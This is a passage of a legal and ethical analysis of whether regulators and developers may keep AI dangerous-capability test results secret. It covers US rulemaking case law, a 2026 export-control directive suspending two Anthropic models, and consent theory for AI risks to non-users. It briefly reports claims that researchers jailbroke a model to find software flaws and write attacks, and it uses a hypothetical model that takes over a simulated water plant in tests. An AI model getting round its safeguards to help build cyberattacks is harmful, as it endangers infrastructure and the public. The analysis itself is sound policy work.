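The quickest way to find out whether section 15(b) covers chatbots would be for the CPSC to state its position, or for a developer to file a report and see whether the agency accepts it. A court could still disagree about the meaning of "article". Congress could remove the doubt by changing the definition. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products for liability purposes. The bill would not by itself create a duty to report findings to the CPSC.

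Courts would also have to decide whether a developer is responsible when a criminal removes or gets round a model's safeguards. The most informative case would involve a developer that had found the weakness in testing and released the model anyway. If the developer lost, companies would have to report or warn about results from models without safeguards. If it won because the criminal's act relieved it of responsibility, most findings about cyberattacks and weapons, however alarming, would stay outside product law.

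In California, the judge may have to decide whether a company can advertise its safeguards while withholding test results that cast doubt on them. In Europe, the first orders to disclose evidence under the new directive will show whether courts consider dangerous-capability tests relevant to an ordinary injury claim, and how much of the results claimants may repeat in public.

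## Whether regulators may act on evidence the public cannot see

Whether an American regulator may act on secret test results can depend on how it acts. Suppose an agency decides that any model that takes over a simulated water plant in at least 5 of 20 attempts needs extra safeguards before release, but refuses to show anyone the tests that led it to choose 5. If the agency set this threshold by ordinary regulation, a court would probably send the regulation back to the agency. If it instead imposed the threshold in a letter to a developer under export-control law, or persuaded the developer to accept it voluntarily, the same secrecy might be lawful.

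### How an American agency makes a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets out the usual procedure for making federal rules. An agency publishes a notice with the substance of the proposed rule or a description of the issues, and anyone can send written comments. The agency considers the comments, answers the significant ones, and publishes the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose. People harmed by the rule can then ask a court to set it aside as arbitrary or beyond the agency's powers.

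Judges defer to agencies on technical questions, but they look for a rational connection between the evidence and the rule. They also judge a rule only by the reasons the agency gave when making it, so government lawyers can't supply new ones in court.

Commenters who haven't seen the tests can say only that the threshold of 5 seems too high or too low. If they could read the tests, they might notice that the simulated plant still used the software's default password, which would make every model look more dangerous than it is. The agency would have to answer that comment, and if it didn't, a judge could ask why.

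### The duty to show the data

The courts first required agencies to disclose such data in a case about dust from cement kilns. In 1971 the EPA limited new kilns to 0.30 pounds of dust per ton of material fed in. Its evidence that companies could meet the limit included a test at a Pennsylvania plant that had reported about 0.20 pounds, but the agency did not release the details until four months after it adopted the rule. An engineer who examined them for a cement company found faulty sampling and put the correct figure at about 0.40, which would mean the plant had exceeded the limit.

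The EPA put an engineer's analysis in the file and did not reply to it. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sent the agency's rule back without deciding whether the engineer was right. The court held that an agency should not make rules from data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows.

Another appeals court applied the idea in *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977). To prevent botulism, the Food and Drug Administration had ordered producers to heat smoked fish to temperatures that one company said would ruin its whitefish. The agency had not shown commenters the studies it relied on. The court refused to enforce the rule against the company's whitefish because hiding the basic data was "akin to rejecting comment altogether". It saw no good reason for such secrecy except to protect trade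 secrets or national security, the two reasons that developers and officials usually give for withholding AI findings.

In *American Radio Relay League, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008), amateur radio operators challenged a rule that let companies send broadband over power lines, which can interfere with radio signals. The Federal Communications Commission had concluded, based partly on its own field tests, that the risk of interference was low. It released five of the studies only after the rule was final, with parts blacked out. The D.C. Circuit held that this violated the Administrative Procedure Act, because an agency that relies on a study can't show the public only the parts it likes.

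Under this case law, a regulator that based a rule on M's test would have to disclose the score of 3 in 20 and enough about the simulated plant for others to criticise it, not just the conclusion that M was too dangerous. But the duty covers only evidence the agency relied on, and a challenger has to show that the secrecy did some harm.

Judge Tatel sat on the panel that ruled for the radio operators, and 15 years later he wrote the decision that let the aviation regulator withhold Boeing's documents from Flyers Rights. The two rulings are consistent because FOIA lets an agency withhold a document if it proves an exemption applies, while an agency making a rule may have to choose between keeping a study secret and using it.

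### Kavanaugh's objection

Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the same panel, wrote in a separate opinion in *American Radio Relay League, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* that the *Portland Cement* doctrine "cannot be squared with the text" of the APA's section on rulemaking. That section requires notice of the proposed rule or of the issues, but does not require agencies to disclose data. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), a nuclear power case decided after the cement and whitefish rulings, the Supreme Court had told judges not to add procedures to the ones Congress chose.

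Like Kavanaugh, the law professors Jack Beermann and Gary Lawson have attacked the doctrine (Brooker 2020). Its defenders can reply that a right to comment is worth little if nobody can see the evidence. They can also base the duty to disclose on a different part of the APA, because a court can't easily tell whether a rule is arbitrary if critics couldn't test the evidence behind it. Kavanaugh allowed that the doctrine might make sense as policy in some cases, but he now sits on the Supreme Court, which could abolish it.

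### Ways round the duty

Agencies can skip notice and comment to the extent that a rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". This exception easily covers rules about how the Navy stores shells, but a rule about which chatbots Americans can buy is a weaker fit. Officials could still argue that finding out which models can attack military networks is a military function. Even when the public loses its chance to comment, a court can normally review whether the finished rule is reasonable.

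Export controls are even harder to challenge in court. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress exempted officials' actions under the law from the rulemaking and judicial review sections of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). A challenger can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers, but can't use the APA to argue that the evidence was weak.

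The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most export controls, can require a company to get a licence without writing a rule. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in Lawfare that BIS can send the company an "is informed" letter, which imposes the requirement immediately.

Officials can also avoid the Administrative Procedure Act by asking companies to comply instead of ordering them to. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that nobody outside government can comment on the classified criteria under Executive Order 14409, as they could on an ordinary federal standard. The firm adds that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the criteria, and warns that voluntary frameworks tend to become expected practice once enough companies join. Courts sometimes treat a supposedly non-binding document as a rule if the agency enforces it like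 one. But someone has to sue first, and a company that wants the government's goodwill may not want to.

| | Ordinary rule | Export-control letter | Voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the public comment first? | Yes | No | No |
| Must officials disclose their evidence? | Yes, under current case law | Not to the public; the company may have a constitutional claim to some of it | No |
| What can a court review? | Whether the evidence and reasons support the rule | Mainly constitutional rights and whether officials exceeded their powers | Little, unless officials treat it as binding |

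### Secret working law

American law restricts secret rules more than secret evidence. FOIA requires agencies to publish rules that apply generally and to make their policies available. An agency normally can't enforce an unpublished rule against someone who didn't know about it. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the FOIA exemption for internal deliberations doesn't protect an agency's "working law", meaning the policies and reasons it actually applies.

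The best argument for releasing the framework that Protect Democracy is suing to see is that a finished framework officials use to decide who gets a model first looks a lot like working law. The government could answer that a framework nobody has to join isn't law.

Even if Protect Democracy won its working-law argument, it might not get the framework, because that argument defeats the exemption for deliberations but not the one for properly classified information. The government cited both exemptions in its refusal letter of October 30, although a White House official had suggested in August that the framework was unclassified. A company that officials have briefed also knows the rule, so officials may be able to enforce it against that company even though its customers and competitors have never read it.

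### What judges do with secret evidence

The Supreme Court considered a legal duty that nobody outside government could check in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). The Navy had built storage in Hawaii that could hold nuclear weapons, and a peace group wanted it to publish a study of the environmental risk. The Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to store nuclear weapons there. The Court held that the Navy had to write a study for its own use if it planned to store the weapons, but didn't have to publish classified material. It also held that no court could establish whether the Navy had complied, because whether it planned to store the weapons was secret.

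San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a group living near the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, challenged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's refusal to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on the plant's used fuel. The commission had refused partly because it said it couldn't discuss such things in public. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected that argument, reasoning that an agency can study a risk without publishing the details. The commission then did a study and concluded that the risk was insignificant. The group asked for a closed hearing where it could examine the sensitive evidence, but the commission refused. In 2011 the same court upheld that refusal, which left the group unable to test the commission's conclusion.

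A company that loses property has a stronger claim to see the evidence than the public does. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the Navy used for training. President Obama ordered it to sell them after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign purchases for security risks. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision itself. But in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process still entitled the company to be told of the decision, to see the unclassified evidence behind it, and to have a chance to rebut that evidence, though not to see the classified evidence.

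In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld an act of Congress that would ban the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The government had given the court classified material that TikTok's lawyers couldn't see, but the justices relied only on the public record. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns".

The TikTok decision suggests governments can sometimes defend a restriction on a popular product without relying on secret evidence. But legislators received classified briefings before they voted, and the public can't tell how many would have voted the same way without those briefings.

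### The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department used one of these letters against Anthropic on June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order creating the voluntary review. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), Anthropic had given the government an early look at its latest model and had worked with officials to reduce the risks.

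The letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and on its own staff. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's complaint. It couldn't separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

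In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak of Fable. The company believed the concern came from a report it had reviewed, in which someone got the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws in a demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work.

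Press reports had given a different account. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises them as saying that an American company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the model's safeguards and use it to find unknown flaws and write working attacks. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that an unnamed senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in its response to the concerns.

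These two accounts would justify different decisions. If the jailbreak exposed only what rival models already offered, suspending Fable did little for security, but if it made new attacks possible, acting quickly may have mattered more than following procedure. Outsiders couldn't tell which account was closer to the truth without the report.

The government still hadn't published the directive three days later, when a former government lawyer discussed it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The public first read the letter on June 16, when Bloomberg published it.

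### Whether using a chatbot is an export

The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought that public reports of the models' hacking ability gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but that using these grounds to cover every foreign person was unprecedented.

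Both depend on treating access to a model as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who types a question into Fable never sees its source code or its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export, and a bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't already have that power.

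The government's best reply is probably that access can give away the technology bit by bit through distillation, in which someone asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. People can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner that version as releasing the source code.

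Under the first ground, Congress allowed controls on emerging technologies that officials from several agencies had identified together, and it required this process to include public notice and comment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the directive had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Even if he meant that a letter to a single company needs no review of its own, that would not explain when the agencies had identified AI models as an emerging technology, or when the public could comment.

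### How the directive ended

On June 26 the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but left the requirement for Fable 5 in place. Protect Democracy said in a complaint filed in September that neither the partners' names nor the criteria for choosing them were public.

The controls lasted 18 days. The department lifted all of them on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

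Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, had already sued to overturn the directive. The American legal-technology company, which has staff in Canada, filed the suit on June 23, according to The Next Web. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform, and that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control law. Once the government lifted the controls, the court may have had nothing left to overturn.

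### What a challenger could have demanded

Nobody could have relied on *Portland Cement*, because the Commerce Department had made no rule and had acted under a law that Congress exempted from most of the APA. The other requests a person could make depended on who they were.

Anthropic had the best claim, since it could have argued from *Ralls* that the government had taken away its ability to sell a product and therefore owed it the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply. If the jailbreak report came from a private company, much of it was probably unclassified. The government could have answered that due process allows it to act first in an emergency and hear the company afterwards. Anthropic would also have had to show that it had lost constitutionally protected property, which is less obvious for access to a model than for a wind farm, as in *Ralls*.

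Legion's position was weaker because due process mainly protects people the government acts against directly, and Legion had lost the model because Anthropic switched it off. Legion could still argue that the directive was unlawful, but winning that argument wouldn't have required officials to reveal the jailbreak report.

An ordinary user could have requested the letter under FOIA, which still applies to export controls, but would probably have waited much longer than the four days Bloomberg took to publish it. A water company that wanted to know whether Fable could attack its software had no more right to the evidence than that user, even though the evidence might have mattered most to the company.

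### Legitimacy and private review

Critics of the directive argued mainly that nobody could check it. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objected to using export controls against a single disfavoured company without published criteria, and called the directive the compulsory approval system that the June order had disclaimed. The Cato Institute argued that if such restrictions were lawful and necessary, the administration should also have limited comparable models from other labs. The administration may have had a good reason to treat Fable differently, but nobody could tell whether it did without seeing its criteria.

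A defender of secrecy can answer that a judge could read the evidence in private and tell the public whether it supported the regulator's decision. People accept many decisions they can't check because they trust the person who checked them.

Courts can assess officials' risk claims well when the question is whether the officials are acting in good faith. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons. In *Anthropic v. DOW* (2026), a federal court in California compared the Pentagon's stated fear of sabotage with the government's conduct, including its use of Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive settings. The court concluded that the label was unlawful retaliation and that the Pentagon should have given the company a hearing first.

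But courts don't always look that closely. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law because it didn't want judges managing military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court upheld the designation, ruling that weighing the risks of new technology was the defence secretary's job. One judge dissented, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Readers of the two rulings can at least compare the judges' reasoning.

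Judges are less likely to catch a technical mistake. The error in the cement test, if it was one, came to light because an engineer who knew how to sample dust read the details. A judge reading the same papers alone would probably have seen a respectable test with a result well under the limit. Fable presents a similar problem, because checking whether rival models could find the same flaws means running them on the same code. Sagar worries that judges lack the expertise to assess the harm of disclosure, and they may be no better at assessing how serious a jailbreak is.

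A court can review secret evidence in private only if somebody sues. A developer has a strong reason to sue when a regulator wrongly blocks its product. If the regulator wrongly clears the product on secret evidence, the developer has no reason to sue, and the people it puts at risk don't know there is anything to challenge. Court review is therefore a much better safeguard against overly cautious decisions than against overly permissive ones.

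Other security cases offer a partial remedy. In some British cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the person who can't see it. The American court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance can appoint cleared outsiders, including technical experts. A cleared expert could have tried the alleged jailbreak on Fable and its competitors and reported to a judge within days, without publishing the method.

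That would largely answer the objection that a decision might be wrong. It wouldn't fully answer the objection that people are entitled to see the reasons for decisions that bind them, even when those decisions are right. This second objection is strongest against a general threshold, because a threshold applies to every developer for years. It is weaker against a short emergency order, provided that officials publish their reasons once the danger has passed.

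### The Gold Standard Science order

The Trump administration has itself argued that agencies should show their evidence. In *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order of May 2025, the president told agencies to use science that is reproducible and open about error and uncertainty. Under the order, agencies should publish the data, analyses and, where possible, models behind scientific information that is likely to have a clear and substantial effect on important policies or business decisions.

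A government test that leads officials to suspend a product with millions of users seems to fit that description, as does a benchmark used to decide which models the government reviews. The White House science office, which was responsible for writing guidance for agencies on the 2025 order, is also one of the offices refusing to release the AI framework.

The order on science allows agencies to follow other policies that protect national security and confidential business information, so there is no outright contradiction. It also gives nobody a right to sue. Scientists warned that it could let political appointees reject inconvenient research by declaring it below standard. For AI findings, the order is useful mainly as an argument. Officials who accept it would need to explain why the number of attempts in a hacking test, or the margin of error in a score, has to stay secret along with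 the attack.

### What would settle the matter

A Supreme Court ruling on *Portland Cement* would settle whether agencies making ordinary rules must disclose their data. If the court sided with Kavanaugh, a future AI regulator could propose the threshold of 5 and keep M's test results secret unless Congress required otherwise. If the court kept the doctrine, it might still have to decide how far the national security exception the judges mentioned in the whitefish case extends to a consumer product.

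That ruling would not affect export-control letters. A court reviewing those would have to decide whether access to a model is an export. If it isn't, the Commerce Department can't use the export-control law to suspend a chatbot, and the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act would no longer help the department much. Congress could give the department's Bureau of Industry and Security that power by passing the bill on remote access, but unless Congress added conditions, officials could use the power on secret evidence too.

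The government could be more open without any new law. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control with technical criteria, using a temporary category for technologies it has not yet classified. Developers would know in advance what worried officials, and outsiders could debate the criteria even if they never saw the results for a particular model.

A statute could settle more than any single case. In its statement, Anthropic called for a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company has an interest in making its models harder to suspend, but the idea can be judged on its merits. Congress could let officials suspend a model at once in an emergency if they give the developer their evidence within a few days, publish an unclassified summary, and let an outside expert with a security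 clearance repeat the test. The suspension would lapse after perhaps 30 days unless a judge extended it. The law would also need to make officials publish their reasons when they clear a model that has crossed a danger threshold, so that others could catch models cleared by mistake.

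## Consent to AI risks by users and by people who never use the products

If officials cleared Model M by mistake, the people in danger would include residents of the town downstream who have never used a chatbot. METR and other critics object that developers put the public at risk without its consent, which suggests that people could have consented if someone had told them the facts. That is partly true of users but much harder to defend for non-users.

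### What informed consent requires

*The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) reports wide agreement on five elements of informed consent in medicine. The doctor discloses the relevant information, and the patient understands it, decides voluntarily, is competent to decide, and consents.

They think this list describes hospital rules better than it describes consent itself. A doctor who needs an operation may already know the risks, and can give informed consent without disclosure. A patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders hasn't authorised the treatment. To authorise it, the patient has to intentionally give the doctor permission and accept some responsibility for what follows.

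Faden and Beauchamp distinguish autonomous authorisation, in which a person knowingly and freely agrees to something, from "effective" consent, which only has to satisfy an institution's rules. In their example, a well-informed 19-year-old gives a kidney to her twin in a state where people can't legally consent to surgery until they are 21. She has authorised the operation, but her consent isn't effective. Someone who clicks "I agree" on a chatbot's sign-up page is often in the opposite position, because the click may be legally binding even if they don't know what they agreed to.

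### A user who accepts the terms

*Disclosure.* *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and Birhane, 2026) examines the terms people must accept to use six generative AI services. All six disclaimed any assurance about the service's quality, availability or appropriateness, even for paying customers. Users can't learn from such a disclaimer what the model can do. M's terms could disclaim everything without mentioning that M took over a simulated water plant in 3 of 20 attempts. An expert who had read that result in a safety report wouldn't need the terms to repeat it, but if the result is secret, no outsider can know it.

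*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) reports that users tend not to read terms or later updates, and that the language is often too complex for them to fully consent to. Most users' consent would therefore be poorly informed even if the terms included M's score, which weakens the complaint about secrecy. But some users rely on others to read the terms for them, such as hospital staff whose IT department checks a model before anyone may use it.

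Consent can also go out of date. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), which is mainly about people whose data goes into AI systems, discusses how consent could change along with a system instead of being a one-time decision. Subscribers have a similar problem, because someone who accepted the terms in January may be talking to a different model by June.

Take-it-or-leave-it terms don't by themselves make consent involuntary. Patients can consent to surgery without being able to redesign the operation, and most people can choose another chatbot or none. Employees whose manager requires them to use M have less choice.

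Most adults are competent to accept ordinary terms. But a sign-up page may not even detect that the user is a child, whereas a doctor can talk to a patient who seems confused.

Consent to the water-plant risk fails on authorisation. In Faden and Beauchamp's account, people who authorise an act use "whatever right, power, or control" they have in the situation. Users have the right to let M work on their own files and risk losing them, but they have no right to put the town's water at risk, so even a perfectly informed user couldn't authorise that.

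The effect of secrecy on users therefore depends on the finding. If the developer hides that M sometimes deletes its users' files, it takes away their right to decide whether to accept that risk. Users lose no such decision when the developer hides the water-plant result, because they are in the same position as neighbours who don't use M.

### A person who never uses the product

Non-users meet almost none of the conditions for consent, because nobody asks them. They get no terms to read or understand, and they may be competent to decide, but they have no decision to make. They also can't refuse the risk the way a patient can refuse an operation, because a developer can't release M to the world and exempt one objector's water supply from the risk.

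Suppose 1 billion of the world's 8 billion people use an AI model, and a disaster it causes is equally likely to harm anyone. About seven in eight of the people harmed would be non-users.

Real harm would fall unevenly. An attack on a water plant would hurt people in one place, and an AI agent's mistakes would mostly hurt the people who use it. But users would make up half of the victims only if they were seven times as likely as non-users to be harmed. That ratio is plausible for deleted files, but there is little reason to expect it for biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure.

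People who never use M can benefit from it as well as bear its risks. Their doctor may use it, or their water company may use it to find flaws in its own software. Their position is also not new, since nobody could opt out of the risk from nuclear weapons either.

### Why individual consent cannot be the standard

If M could be released only after everyone at risk had agreed, any one person could block it for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that in medicine, a single patient can overrule many expert physicians. That is tolerable because the refusal mostly affects the patient. If only one person in a million objected to M, 8,000 people worldwide could each block its release.

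The same rule would also block most ordinary activities. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines one resident vetoing a neighbour's driving while the neighbour vetoes the resident's coal fire, which creates "a society of stalemates". Blocking M could be risky too, because engineers might have used it to find and repair the flaws in the plant's software. A resident worried about those flaws could therefore object to keeping M off the market.

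Van de Poel (2015) argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that there are also practical problems with consent. It may be impossible to identify everyone a new technology could affect, and the information they would need to give it may not exist yet.

Van de Poel considers a compromise by Martin and Schinzinger, who wrote a textbook on engineering ethics. They propose widely sharing the information a rational person would need and letting a group consent on behalf of people with similar interests and exposure to the risk. Van de Poel asks whether the group would have to be unanimous. If so, the compromise may still be too strict. If a majority is enough, it is doubtful that the result is still informed consent, although it might be justified in some other way.

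Philosophers have proposed several other ways to decide when one person may expose another to a risk.

### Compensation

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a risk of violating someone's rights must be before imposing it no longer violates those rights. He found no principled threshold. A society could ban a risky activity, allow it if those responsible compensate the people they harm, or allow it if they compensate everyone they expose to the risk.

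Suppose M creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that would seriously poison 4,000 of the town's 40,000 residents, and that fair compensation is $1 million per victim. The developer could pay every resident $10 a year for bearing the risk, a total of $400,000 a year. Or it could pay only the victims, after an attack. The average cost is the same, but the developer would pay nothing in nearly every year and owe $4 billion at once if an attack happened.

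Paying only the victims is much simpler, but it works only if the developer has the money, and Anthropic's warning to investors suggests that even insurers might not be able to cover a catastrophe. When victims die, only their families can be compensated.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) argued that some acts should be illegal even if the victims are fully compensated, because people would live in fear of them. Someone might think a neighbour lucky to have collected $2,000 for a broken arm, yet be terrified if a stranger offered them the same deal for next month.

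Nozick then considered whether secrecy could remove the fear. Suppose attackers paid their victims immediately and bribed them to keep quiet. He thought people would still be afraid, because they would know they lived under such a system and couldn't estimate their own chances of being attacked "when all reports of it are squelched". A shallow secret about M could have a similar effect, although Nozick was writing about assaults rather than test results. Residents who know that officials are withholding findings about water plants may fear something worse than 3 in 20.

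### A fair exchange of risks

Risk analysts often approve an activity if its total benefits exceed its total risks. Hansson objects that this ignores who bears the risk. In his example, a repairman can fix a gas leak but has a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion. The alternative is to release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman is sent and ten if the gas is released. Hansson thinks it could still be rational not to send him, because it may be unfair to put so much of the risk on one person.

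He starts from a right not to be exposed to risks by other people, and asks when society may override it. He tries five rules in turn:

1. **A greater benefit outweighs the risk.** This would let M's developer endanger the town for the sake of subscribers on another continent.
2. **The benefit goes to the person at risk.** This would stop nearly all driving, because most other people's car journeys do a resident no good.
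3. **As an alternative, people share the same risk and each gains from the arrangement.** This permits driving, but not exchanges of different risks. For example, two people might each live beside a factory that makes something only the other one uses.
4. **The risk is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage.** This permits such exchanges. It would also permit a society in which a lower class did all the dangerous work and was only slightly better off than outside society.
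5. **The system is also equitable.** This is the rule Hansson proposes.

Under the fifth rule, a resident who never uses M could still have no complaint if frontier AI brought them a fair share of benefits, such as better medicine. But whether they receive a fair share depends on what counts as the system. If it includes all of modern technology, nearly everyone gains, and M's developer could count vaccines and clean water among the benefits. If it includes only frontier models, a subsistence farmer with no internet connection may bear some of the risk and get almost no benefit. Hansson presents the rule as preliminary and says it needs further specification.

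### Justifying a risk to each person

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism replaces actual consent with a test of whether anyone could reasonably object. An act is wrong if every set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People can object only on their own behalf, so small benefits to many people can't be added together. It would be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because his objection is far stronger than any one of theirs.

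Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risks. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses an Amish farmer called Jeb, who never flies but loses an arm when debris falls off an aeroplane. Jeb is one of ten million people who live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel. Each has a one in a million lifetime chance of such an injury, so about ten will suffer one.

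*Ex ante* contractualists consider Jeb's position before anything has happened. He can object only to a tiny risk, and passengers would lose much more if nobody could fly, so air travel is permissible. *Ex post* contractualists point out that somebody is almost certain to suffer a terrible injury, and that this person's objection outweighs any passenger's. Their view seems to require banning flying, which most people find absurd.

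Endörfer argues that the *ex ante* view is callous because it can justify compensating Jeb only for the risk he ran. If the compensation for a lost arm is $1 million, Jeb would get only $1 for a one in a million chance of losing his. Endörfer thinks the *ex post* view can explain why Jeb should get the full amount, and that it needn't be as strict as its critics suppose.

The farmer is in much the same position as our resident, but falling debris is a poor model for a catastrophe. Suppose M has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster that kills all ten million people in a region. Each person faces the same odds as Jeb, and the average number of victims is again ten, but almost certainly nobody will be hurt. Endörfer says that even *ex post* contractualists might give less weight to an unlikely harm when they can't foresee any victim. *Ex post* contractualism, which seems to ban air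 travel, might therefore allow M.

### Conditions for experimental technology

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if society has little experience operating it, and argues that introducing one amounts to an experiment on the public. Frontier models would usually qualify, since developers often replace them before anyone has much experience with them. Van de Poel draws on the ethics of medical research to propose 16 conditions for such experiments.

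| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first; monitor the risks while protecting privacy; be able and willing to change or stop the experiment; contain risks as far as reasonably possible; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid locking society in; don't undermine society's resilience |
| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
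| Respecting autonomy | Inform the subjects; get approval from democratically legitimised bodies; let subjects influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Justice | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them further or make sure they particularly benefit; distribute hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible, or compensate for it |

M's developer did some of this when it tested M on a simulated plant. Giving trusted partners early access is another way to scale up gradually. But no elected body approved M's release, and the town's residents can't opt out. The developer could withdraw M for everyone only if it has never let people download it.

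Van de Poel accepts that collective approval could let a majority sacrifice a few people for everyone else's good. He relies on the conditions about influence, withdrawal and justice to prevent this. Since non-users can't withdraw from AI risks, their protection would have to depend more on the conditions about influence and justice.

### Whether secrecy takes anything from non-users

The argument that secrecy violates consent is hard to apply to people who never use the product. A resident who has read that M succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts still can't refuse the risk. If non-users can't consent even when they are fully informed, secrecy doesn't deprive them of consent.

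This seems correct as a claim about individual consent. Anyone who wants findings published for the sake of non-users needs a different argument. The usual one is that people authorise public risks collectively, through laws and elected bodies, instead of consenting individually, and that they need information to do this properly.

The information may not have to be public. A legislative committee could read M's file in a closed room and approve the release on everyone's behalf. Even in medicine, Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient can authorise a doctor to make all the decisions. Voters could likewise support a law that requires a regulator to apply the threshold of 5 in 20 and keep the scores secret.

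A patient who hands over decisions has to understand that they are doing so. For voters, the equivalent is Thompson's second-order publicity, along with some idea of how well the arrangement is working, since they would otherwise have no basis for changing it. This is a good reason to publish the rules and conclusions, but a weak reason to publish every score.

A more awkward objection is that the public has hardly authorised these risks collectively, so secrecy has little consent to undermine. Congress never voted on the federal review, and the state laws don't require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Developers don't seem to consult the public much either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer zero percent for how it decides what risk is tolerable, after finding no evidence that the developer had asked the public or regulators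 what level would be acceptable.

Supporters of publication can answer that people won't demand a say in a risk they have never heard of. This is a reason to reveal that a danger exists, even where nobody yet has the power to approve or reject it. Van de Poel quotes a 2007 European expert group that similarly complained that society is in an "unavoidably experimental state" which is usually kept out of public view.

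Secrecy can also keep non-users from knowing whether they are getting what is supposed to replace their consent. A poisoned resident can't claim compensation from M's developer without evidence that M was involved. Residents also can't judge whether the exchange is fair without knowing the size of the risk. Scanlon's test is the exception, because someone with access to the file could apply it alone. But if that person worked for the developer, the company would be judging its own case.

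### The emergency research rule

American medicine already has a procedure for exposing people to a risk when nobody can ask them first. For example, researchers testing a treatment for patients whose hearts have stopped can't ask the unconscious patients for consent, and the treatment can't wait for a relative to arrive. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a "narrow exception" for such studies in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II* (1996).

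The exception is 21 CFR 50.24, published in the eCFR as *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*. An ethics board has to find that the patients' lives are in danger, that existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, that the study could directly benefit the people in it, and that it couldn't practicably go ahead without the exception. The researchers need the FDA's written permission before they start, according to the FDA's *Guidance for Institutional Review Boards, Clinical Investigators, and Sponsors*.

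Several of the rule's other requirements could be adapted for M.

| Emergency research | A possible version for M |
|---|---|
| Researchers have no reasonable way to identify future patients in advance | Nobody can predict which town an attacker would choose |
| Someone consults representatives of the communities involved | The regulator consults water companies and local officials |
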